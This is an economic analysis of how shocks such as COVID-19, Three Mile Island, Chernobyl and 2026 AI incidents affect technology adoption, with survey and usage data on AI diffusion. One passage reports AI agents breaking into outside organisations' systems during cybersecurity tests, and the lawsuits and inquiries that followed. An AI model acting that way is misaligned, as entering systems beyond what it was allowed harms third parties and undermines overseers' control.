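The boldest claim came from the consultancy McKinsey. Its *A pandemic digital silver lining* (2020) reported that companies had digitised many activities 20 to 25 times faster than before. McKinsey surveyed 899 executives and senior managers in July 2020, according to CRN's *COVID-19 Accelerating Digital Transformation*. It asked them how long a change would have taken before the crisis and how long it actually took. They estimated that increasing spending on data security would have taken 449 days and said it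 took about 24, or 19 times faster.

The 449 days are executives' guess, made after a dramatic few months, about how long a project that never happened would have taken. The other number is also doubtful, because executives were probably counting only the time to the decision or the first step. They said that building spare capacity into their supply chains had taken about 30 days, yet manufacturers faced shortages for the next two years. The comparison also leaves out companies that tried to make a change and failed. McKinsey sells advice on digital transformation, so it had an interest in the result, but the survey is still a useful record of what executives believed in the summer of 2020.

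### Why the surveys disagree

A firm that had planned to install an automated production-planning system in 2020 might have postponed it when the pandemic arrived, bought 50 laptops and a video-meeting subscription, and started collecting customers' signatures electronically. Gathmann and colleagues would count it as a firm that invested because of the pandemic. Barth and colleagues would count it as both an adopter and a postponer. Arntz and colleagues would probably find that it had made no frontier investment and lacked the planned system. An executive at the firm could truthfully tell McKinsey that it had introduced remote working in days, when everyone had expected that to take a year.

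| Survey | When managers answered | What counted | Comparison with earlier years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | July 2020 | Changes ranging from remote working to data security | Executives' guesses | Many activities digitised 20 to 25 times faster |
| Barth and colleagues | November 2020 | New technology other than video meetings | None | 41% adopted, 38% postponed |
| Gathmann and colleagues | February 2021 | Laptops, software, remote access, internet, security, IT staff | None | Two-thirds invested, half because of the pandemic |
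| Arntz and colleagues | October 2021 to July 2022 | Equipment that largely runs itself | Investments since 2016, and plans from 2016 | 1.4 years of investment lost |

Definitions explain much of the gap between the two German studies. It also matters that neither Gathmann and colleagues nor Barth and colleagues report what share of firms buy digital equipment in an ordinary year. If that share were 60%, a figure of two-thirds in 2020 would be an increase of only about seven points. Asking firms whether they invested because of the pandemic helps, but a manager can honestly say yes about a purchase the firm would otherwise have made a year later. The question also misses projects that the pandemic stopped, unless the survey asks about postponement separately, as the Norwegian one did.

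Memory may also contribute, because managers questioned during an emergency remember what they had just bought better than what they had dropped. The later survey also relied on memory, since it asked people to date investments from up to six years before. But forgetting would tend to remove the older investments, which would make the slowdown look smaller than it was.

### Which technologies sped up

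The evidence supports a narrower claim than McKinsey's. The pandemic sped up the adoption of tools that already worked and that dealt with the immediate problem of meeting, treating or selling to people at a distance. It appears to have slowed the adoption of other advanced technology, most clearly in factories. I think the speedup is well established. The evidence for the slowdown comes mostly from one German study, with some support from Norway, and the finding could be wrong for countries where the economy recovered faster, such as the United States.

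The Norwegian answers suggest that firms slowed down only partly because they were waiting for uncertainty to clear. Among firms that postponed new technology, 55% mentioned uncertainty, but 63% said the pandemic had made changes harder to carry out and 55% had trouble getting deliveries. A factory cannot easily install a new control system when engineers cannot travel and parts are late. A video-meeting subscription needs neither engineers nor parts, so video meetings could spread within a fortnight while the same emergency delayed the control system.

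## Accidents, attacks and restrictions: shocks that a technology brings on itself

A reactor accident can happen only once someone has built reactors, so it is not an external shock in the sense used so far. COVID-19, by contrast, would have closed offices even if no one had invented video calls. Accidents also become more likely as a technology spreads. If each reactor had a one-in-2,000 chance of a serious accident each year, a world with 40 reactors would have an accident about every 50 years, and a world with 400 would have one about every five. Greater capability can add to the risk too, since an AI system can break into another company's network by mistake only if it is able to break in at all.

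These shocks can speed up or slow down adoption. An accident may scare off buyers or lead to rules that make the technology more expensive, while an attack may force its victims to adopt the same technology in self-defence. The effect is harder to measure than that of a flood or a strike because places that use a technology heavily have more accidents with it. A simple comparison could therefore suggest that accidents increase adoption even if they reduce it. The cleanest evidence comes from those who had no part in the accident. For example, a nuclear accident in Pennsylvania was close to an external shock for a French power company.

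### Reactor orders before and after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water, and about half its core melted. People within 16 km received roughly 4% of the radiation a European normally receives in a year, according to figures in Csereklyei (2013), *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned for days, spreading radioactive material over much of Europe.

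The American figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. The worldwide figures come from *L'énergétique nucléaire*, a 1987 article by Char and Csik, two officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The worldwide figures leave out projects that builders had cancelled or suspended by then, so they understate activity in the 1970s.

| Period | US reactor orders | US orders cancelled | Construction starts worldwide | Operable US reactors at end of period |
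|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–74 | 129 | 16 | 102 | 55 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 105 | 70 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 | 76 | 78 |
| 1983–86 | 0 | 16 | 44 | 101 |
| 1987–90 | 0 | 4 | – | 112 |

American reactor orders fell by 90% before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot have caused that fall. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, mostly blame money and weak demand. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but growth fell to around 3% by the end of the decade. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, and by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that took a decade to earn anything. Soon after the accident, Time reported in *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* that reactor costs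 had more than doubled and that average construction time had grown from seven years in 1970 to twelve.

Koomey and Hultman also point out that about 40% of all cancellations came before 1979, but this figure may understate the accident's effect on reactors already on order. Utilities had about 180 unfinished reactors on order at some point in 1975–78, and they cancelled 21% of them in those four years. They had about 125 at the end of 1978, and cancelled 38% of those in the next four years. The risk that an unfinished reactor would be cancelled almost doubled. Some of the increase must be due to interest rates, and some to the many remaining projects that had barely begun and were cheap to drop. But Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules after the accident raised costs and delayed some plants.

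The accident could hardly have reduced new reactor orders further, because utilities had placed only two in 1978. Its main possible effect on orders was to prevent a recovery when interest rates came down.

### What happened in other countries

There is little sign that Three Mile Island slowed reactor construction worldwide. Builders started an average of 19 reactors a year in both 1977–79 and 1980–83. Csereklyei likewise finds no worldwide effect from the accident in data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, but a large one from Chernobyl.

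The method behind these estimates is shaky. Csereklyei did not know how long each accident's effect lasted, so for every country the study tries 30,504 combinations of durations and keeps the one that fits best. A search that wide will find patterns in noise. It finds, for example, that a 1969 accident in Switzerland held back Chinese reactors until 2004, which Csereklyei rejects as implausible. The raw counts of construction starts are easier to trust. Starts had already dropped to 10 in 1984 and 13 in 1985, and Chernobyl seems to have nearly stopped them. There was just one in 1986, and Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023* puts the yearly number in the low single digits throughout the 1990s and early 2000s.

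Across 34 countries, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, find a sharp break in the number of reactors in operation at the time of the Chernobyl accident, mostly in democracies. But that number reflects decisions made many years earlier. Builders started about 35 reactors a year in 1974–76 and only 20 a year in 1977–80. If a reactor takes about ten years to build, the number opening each year would have dropped sharply in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl. In the United States, the number of operable reactors kept rising until 1990, then levelled off because nobody had ordered one since 1978.

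### Why the slowdown lasted

In 1987 Char and Csik expected nuclear power to recover, arguing that the effects of an accident do not last forever. They forecast between 480 and 600 gigawatts of world capacity by 2000. According to Csereklyei, capacity was 375 gigawatts at the end of 2010.

Part of the explanation is political. In the United States, Makarin and colleagues tracked how individual members of Congress voted as their donations from fossil-fuel companies changed. Larger donations went with fewer pro-nuclear votes only after Chernobyl, and mainly when the vote was close. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after the accident. Companies choose whom to fund, so the American pattern doesn't prove that money changed votes. But politics could plausibly make the effect of a brief fright last, because the accident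 gave nuclear power's competitors an argument they had good reason to keep repeating.

Public opinion had turned earlier. Just before the Three Mile Island accident, according to The Wilson Quarterly, Americans favoured building more nuclear plants by 53% to 29%. After the accident, a majority opposed new plants for the first time, and about 60% still did some years later.

Regulators also changed their requirements while plants were under construction, which made the final cost hard to predict and gave investors a reason to wait. Investors could also choose gas plants, which take about two years to build. Csereklyei estimates that the cost of a nuclear plant in the United States and Europe rose from about $1,700 to $4,500 per kilowatt over three decades, compared with $2,300 to $3,000 in Asia and the Pacific. China, India and South Korea, where governments backed the industry and energy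 demand was growing, resumed building sooner.

US nuclear output still rose by 32% between 1990 and 2003. The number of operable reactors fell from 112 to 104, but operators kept them running for more of the year. Adoption had stopped while operators were still using existing reactors more intensively, and the extra output must have reduced the need for new plants.

### Limits on building AI and limits on using it

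AI also had accidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluator METR investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which the company's models entered real outside systems during tests because a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

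After the incidents, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In November California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A group of nonprofits also asked a court to block the development of more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

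If the nonprofits' suit succeeded, it would limit development, but firms could still use the models they have. Anthropic's delay of its next training run also limits development. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the run would start in January, at least six weeks late, to allow time for work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is not clearly a response to the break-ins. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause affects users more directly because it keeps them from adopting a system that already exists.

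A short delay in development should have little immediate effect on adoption, since most firms use far less AI than they could. It might even encourage some firms to adopt sooner, because those putting off reorganising until next year's easier-to-use model have less reason to wait if that model is late. Six weeks is too short for this to matter much, but a pause of several years could have a significant effect.

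In September 2026 New York City banned generative AI for students in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York's ban could make a good natural experiment because it covers students in the last year of middle school but not those a year older. Researchers would need more than school records to measure use, though, because students can use chatbots on their own phones.

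Reports on these events show that AI agents can cause harm outside a test and that regulators and courts have become involved, but not whether firms or households then used AI less. A fall in use after July would be hard to interpret without comparing firms that had more reason to worry, such as banks with strict security rules, with firms that had less, such as shops without those rules. A growing number of incidents would not show that AI had become more dangerous per task, because people are using it more and investigators are looking harder. Adjusting for use is harder with AI than with nuclear power, where engineers could divide accidents by years of reactor operation.

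Char and Csik had more than a year of hindsight on Chernobyl and still expected a recovery that did not come, so a few months of lawsuits and inquiries are a weak basis for predicting whether the restrictions on AI will last. The nuclear case suggests watching for groups that would gain from keeping the restrictions, and for rules that change so often that firms can't estimate the cost of complying.

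A more serious accident could produce much stricter rules. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that international agreement on AI may become possible only after a crisis. They cite the nuclear safety norms that countries adopted after Chernobyl. Their examples are mostly crises that did lead to new rules, so they don't show how often a crisis has that effect. Stricter rules would not necessarily reduce adoption. A hospital that avoids AI because it cannot judge the risk might start using it once a regulator has set a standard.

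### Defenders who adopt because attackers can

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access so that they could secure their software, because attackers might soon have something similar. The same capability can therefore slow adoption for most potential users while speeding it up for some defenders.

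Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. Defenders depend heavily on finding flaws before anyone exploits them, so the benefit to them was less certain than the threat.

Project Glasswing is also weak evidence of demand, because Anthropic chose the participants. To show that fear of attack speeds up adoption, researchers would need to find that organisations outside the programme bought more AI security tools than they had planned, and that those most exposed to attack increased their spending most. Armed forces have a similar motive to match their rivals, but they can also order their own units to adopt a technology.

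### The push for new encryption

AI can also create a shock for a different technology. Organisations have been moving gradually to quantum-resistant encryption, which should protect data against future quantum computers. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a British official called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

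Official advice became more urgent at once. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up the switch, although officials saw no immediate threat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advised urgent action. Eight technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, did the same, as Young (2026) reports in *Eight tech giants urge encryption upgrade after NSA warning on AI*.

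The deadlines changed much less than the tone of the official advice. The American advice came before an existing deadline of 1 January. Britain's target for the most important work is still 1 January 2031, according to *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) by the IT company KBY Technologies. Officials were already worried before the discovery. In September the G7 countries had warned that attackers could collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later, as Woollacott (2026) describes in *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats*. Waiting is therefore risky, because a later upgrade cannot protect data that someone has already copied.

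By 3 December the only visible response was advice, and no organisation could have replaced much of its encryption in a day. If deployment jumps in early 2027, the existing American deadline may be one reason. To test this, researchers could compare organisations that face the deadline with similar ones that do not, using records of which encryption their systems accept.

Organisations also had a reason to hesitate that week, because Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the standards that are supposed to replace today's encryption. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reports that the NCSC judged that the attack did not threaten the standards and told organisations to keep to their timetables. But Otto notes that researchers expect such attacks to improve, so a company might reasonably fear paying for a new standard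 and then having to replace it.

The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends an approach that can keep pace with faster changes in cryptography. If a company builds its systems so that it can cheaply swap one algorithm for another, it loses less by choosing the wrong one and has less reason to wait. But building systems that way takes time and money, and many organisations would first have to find out where they use encryption.

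## AI usage data: has deployment followed capability without a shock?

At the end of 2025, 18% of American firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used it for their jobs, and 78% of the workforce worked for a firm that had adopted it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) takes these figures from three surveys. They can all be right because each measures something different.

The American figures are a useful test of whether a technology can spread without outside pressure. Between ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and the middle of 2026, the United States had no lockdown or recession that could have forced people to start using AI.

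### What the surveys count

American firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but provide 27% of jobs. Those with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms and provide 56% of jobs. If all of these larger firms used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be about 1% when counted by firm and 56% when weighted by employment.

Allen thinks such differences explain much of the gap between the surveys. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a Census Bureau survey from the same winter, puts adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18% and 78%. Much of the rest probably comes from who answers and what they count as use. The 78% comes from senior executives, who may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. People answering the Census Bureau may think only of substantial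 uses.

Question wording also has a large effect on measured adoption. The Census Bureau first asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau asked about use in any business function instead, and the share jumped to about 18%, a larger increase than over the previous two years.

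Under the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the official data by the consultancy Kent Applied. In October 2026, an executive order led the bureau to change the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new name seems to have made little difference, since the share went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%.

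Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026. A year earlier, a widely shared chart of the same survey had appeared to show large firms giving up AI, as the share using it fell from about 14% to 12% over the summer, but that decline did not continue.

Surveys of individuals give higher figures. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) shows that 61.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. About 45% of workers used it for their jobs. Use at work is not still rising in every survey, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* cites one in which it fell.

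### Payments, hours and tokens

Payment records don't depend on what people remember or choose to report. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses an index from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, to report that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the exact figure as 55.9%, but it covers only Ramp's customers. If they were typical, more than twice as many American firms would be paying for AI as say they use it. The index also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, so it probably understates use among those customers.

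These figures don't measure how intensively people use AI. The closest measure is the share of all work hours in which people use it, which Bick, Blandin and Deming, who ran the survey of adults, estimated at between 1% and 5% in late 2024. Workers reported saving time equal to 1.4% of total hours. According to Poleg, both shares have risen slowly since then.

AI companies can also count tokens, the fragments of words that their models read and write. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. OpenAI employed or paid all the researchers. The number of tokens ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among organisations that had joined by June 2025, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers using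 the product more. Token counts also rise when a model writes longer answers, even if it does no more useful work.

The strictest measure comes from *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to score large listed companies from 1 to 5 based on what they told regulators about AI in their annual reports. In 2025, 11% had AI deeply embedded in their business and another 10% used it in production, up from a combined 5% in 2022. The law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports, which should limit exaggeration. But a company that uses AI heavily may not think investors need to know, and some reported uses could be older forms of machine learning.

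### Comparison with the computer and the internet

Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) report an early result from Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, which found that 39.4% of adults used generative AI about two years after ChatGPT's launch. By comparison, 20% used the internet two years after its launch, and 20% used personal computers after three. The survey's current series gives 44.6% for generative AI in the third quarter of 2024, which makes AI's lead slightly larger. According to Appel and colleagues, most American homes did not have a personal computer until 20 years after the first mass-market model went on sale in 1981.

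The comparison favours AI because it runs on devices most people already owned, and because someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user.

Bick and colleagues found that AI has spread at work only about as fast as the personal computer did, and that the early users of the two technologies were very similar in education and occupation.

### Capability beside adoption

AI capability grew quickly in 2026, so if deployment tracks capability, AI use should have grown quickly too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

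The evaluator METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours they would take a human expert. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that this length has been doubling every several months. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow 3.3-fold in a year.

| Series | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Growth |
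|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best score | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 16.5-fold |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion, third quarter of 2025 | $17 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 12-fold |
| ChatGPT Enterprise tokens | June 2025 | March 2026 | 7-fold |
| The same, existing customers only | June 2025 | March 2026 | nearly 4-fold |
| US firms using AI | 17.3%, November 2025 | 25.0%, November 2026 | 1.4-fold |
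| US workers using generative AI daily at work | 9%, November 2024 | 12%, November 2025 | 1.3-fold |
| US adults using generative AI | 51.9%, second quarter of 2025 | 61.8%, second quarter of 2026 | 1.2-fold |

The amount of AI that customers buy and use has multiplied, as has AI capability, while the number of users has grown steadily. Revenue overstates the pace a little. FRED Blog shows that Anthropic was gaining business customers while OpenAI's share had levelled off, so some of the growth that Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports for Anthropic may have come at OpenAI's expense.

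Comparing multiples is biased against the last three rows, because a share that starts at 52% cannot double. The logistic curve accounts for this limit. With a ceiling of 100%, the speed b was about 0.5 for American firms over the last year and about 3 for the Remote Labor Index.

The speed at which firms adopt AI has also changed little over time. Under the old wording, the rise from 3.7% to 10% in about two years gives a b of about 0.5 as well. If only 60% of firms will ever use AI, b rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Firms are adopting AI several times faster than factories adopted electric motors, but there is little sign that they began using it any faster as the models improved.

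One reason could be that firms need time to respond. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, after the latest survey in the table. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored only about 21%. The survey therefore mostly reflects decisions firms made about much weaker systems.

### What a correlation would show

Capability and adoption both rose throughout this period, so their correlation is bound to be high. The quarterly adoption series for adults has a correlation of 0.99 with time. If METR's task length doubles at a constant rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so it has the same 0.99 correlation with adoption. Anything else that rose steadily in those years, including spending on AI advertising, would correlate with adoption just as closely. Falling prices and growing familiarity could also have caused some of the rise in use. Revenue from users pays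 for better models, so adoption may also increase capability.

The timing of the increases is weak evidence on whether model releases drove them. Use among adults rose fastest in the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, by 3.9 points each time, and slowest in the autumn of 2025, by 1.4 points. But Allen reports that use at work grew more that autumn than in any earlier period. It is hard to see how one model release could explain both the slow growth among adults overall and the fast growth at work.

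Narrower comparisons are more convincing. Appel and colleagues found that the share of conversations with Claude about searching databases and similar sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% after Anthropic added web search in March 2025. This suggests that existing users quickly take up a capability they want. The share of conversations in which people handed Claude a whole task also rose, from 27% to 39% in eight months, but Appel and colleagues can't tell whether this was because the model had improved or people had learned to trust it.

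A better test would look at workers in similar jobs and compare growth in AI use between tasks where models improved a lot and tasks where they barely improved. If use rose much more for the tasks with large improvements, capability would be the likely cause. A small difference wouldn't rule out a later effect, because firms can take years to reorganise.

### Wide but shallow

Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) summarises a survey that asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it. But fewer than 3% of tasks had a majority of workers using AI for them, and no task had more than 70%. Even in occupations where almost everyone used AI, workers used it for different parts of the job.

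Firms show the same pattern. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the state's Department of Commerce, reports that businesses use AI more in sales, marketing and strategy than in production, distribution and supply chains.

Technical suitability explains only part of the variation in AI use between occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Equitable Growth summary, compares actual use with several published predictions of which occupations AI would affect. The predictions explained between 5% and 53% of the differences between occupations. Medical secretaries, for example, had a predicted usage rate of 61% but an actual rate of 16.8%, perhaps because they handle sensitive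 records. Laundry workers had an actual rate of 49%, about twice the prediction, though the occupation is small and the figure may rest on few responses.

Much of the variation was between people doing very similar work, and age, education and sex explained little of it. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, which fits the idea that learning to use it takes effort. But enthusiasts may start earlier and do more with it, so this doesn't prove that experience causes deeper use. If learning is the main obstacle, use should deepen without any shock, though a forced trial like the London Underground strike might speed this up.

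The best-known evidence that AI use is shallow comes from Yotzov and colleagues, to whom executives reported using it for 1.5 hours a week. That figure may understate use by more junior staff. Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career workers sent many more messages to ChatGPT than senior ones, though the sample includes only organisations that had chosen to buy a central subscription.

### What holds firms back

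*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) found that in the winter of 2023–24, the most common reason American firms gave for not using AI was that it did not apply to their business. Some were surely right, but others may not have known what AI could do for them. Many workers in manual jobs have since found uses for it in planning and communication. A firm that thinks AI is irrelevant will not respond to a better model unless something makes it reconsider.

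Firms that have started using AI face different problems. Yu and colleagues argue that models are still not accurate enough to handle many processes from start to finish, that using them well requires new skills and management practices, and that caution makes sense while the risks are unclear. They also cite research by Christos Makridis, which found that workers who clearly understood their employer's plan for AI were more likely to use it often. These explanations come mostly from economists, and managers might give others.

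Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, gives an example of the complementary investment involved in adopting AI. The accounting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP that any competitor could also buy. KPMG then gave it 200,000 pages of its own records of past software projects. Coding errors reportedly fell by half, and consultants said they saved about 90 minutes a day. The difficult part was deciding which of three million documents to include, and a better model would not have removed the need for that work.

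In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that firms, not technology, set the pace of AI adoption, and described use as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). The steady growth in the number of firms using AI supports their view. The rapid growth in existing customers' token use is harder to reconcile with it, unless those customers had spent the previous year learning to use what they had bought.

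### Software and the next bottleneck

Deployment has gone furthest in software. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. No external shock caused this, but Anthropic is not a typical firm, since its engineers know the model unusually well and the company profits from showing what it can do.

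However, code is only an intermediate product. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, far below Claude's share of the code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

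A simple calculation shows how both numbers can be true. Suppose a team needs 100 hours to produce a release and spends 36 of them writing code. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to about 13. The release then takes 77 hours, so the team can produce 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, the other 64 hours would limit the gain to 56%.

In this example, improving the model's coding further would achieve little, because the next bottleneck is the other work a release requires, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and getting approval. AI can help with much of this too, but a firm first has to decide which checks it is willing to hand over. The download figures suggest that demand for new software is also limited.

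Other industries may reach this point more slowly. A programmer can often find out within minutes whether code runs, and a mistake in an unreleased program harms nobody. Feedback is slower in a hospital or a supply chain, and errors do more harm. This may be why production and logistics lag behind marketing, where a person can read a draft before anyone acts on it.

### Effects on jobs and productivity

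So far the measured effects on employment are small. In a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to Tabarrok. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that slower hiring is hurting younger workers more than layoffs are.

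American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the increase began before generative AI had spread. Soto and colleagues compared industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the differences between groups have been fairly stable over time, whereas they should be widening if AI were the cause.

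Imas disagrees in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and thinks official data revised upwards in early 2026 do show signs of gains from AI. Such gains would be hard to see in any case. If workers had turned all the time they reported saving in late 2024 into extra output, productivity would have been about 1.4% higher, with the gain spread over two years. Other causes often change productivity growth by that much from one year to the next.

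*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that American executives believed AI had raised their firms' productivity by more than measurements showed. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect modest effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

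### How much spread without a shock

Almost all initial AI adoption in the United States happened without an external shock, at a pace that firms could predict. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The actual share using AI rose from 20.6% in June to 25.0% at the start of November.

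Outside conditions may still have helped. The pandemic had moved a lot of office work into video calls and shared documents, where AI is easier to use. The tight labour market that followed gave firms a reason to save labour. But neither began in 2023, when AI use took off, so they look more like favourable conditions than triggers.

Daily use at work lags, at 12% of workers in late 2025. Deep integration lags further, particularly outside the technology sector. Yu and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the adoption they found among large companies to technology firms. Their finding that 62% of 76 technology firms had adopted AI, or about 47 firms, suggests the sector made up closer to half of adopters, but either share is far larger than the sector's share of companies. Poorer countries also lag. Appel and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude use in Singapore was 4.6 times what the country's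 working-age population would suggest, compared with 0.2 times in Nigeria.

Deployment lags mostly where a firm has to change how it works, as factories had to for electric motors. The American data can't show whether a shock would speed up deployment in these cases, because none has occurred since AI became widely available.

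## Forecasts: putting adoption lags and shocks into a date for transformative impact

Anyone who forecasts when AI will have a transformative impact has to make assumptions about how fast it will spread and what might speed up or delay that spread. Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about AI itself and partly because some predict when AI will be able to do most jobs, while others predict when it will change the economy.

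### Decades of diffusion

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their median expectation was for AI's transformative effects to take decades. Their main premise is that most barriers to using AI lie outside the AI system. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that better models will not overcome these barriers. People can learn to use a tool on their own, but changing a law or the structure of an industry often requires many people to act together. They note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious.

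That example suggests that even strong pressure can fail to end a delay. But it is extreme, because air traffic control has no competitors. A private company with equipment that old would probably have lost its customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that earlier software already delivered much of the easy productivity gain, so the tasks AI speeds up are rarely the ones that limit how fast the work gets done. This fits the research on programmers, whose coding sped up far more than their releases.

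Kapoor and colleagues kept this view in their November 2026 statement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to set the pace of change. They also criticise those who identify a bottleneck without asking whether it could be eased. In medicine, for example, AI might find drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They want to know whether regulators could speed up trials, perhaps with more testing by computer simulation. The lag then depends partly on reform, and a crisis can bring reform forward, as the pandemic did when Medicare began paying for video appointments at home.

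Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, is hard to dispute, and they say many readers find it almost tautological. But it would be just as true if diffusion took five years. Their claim that diffusion will take decades needs separate support. That support comes mostly from history, and the longest historical lags involved poor countries or expensive equipment.

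### AI that clears its own path

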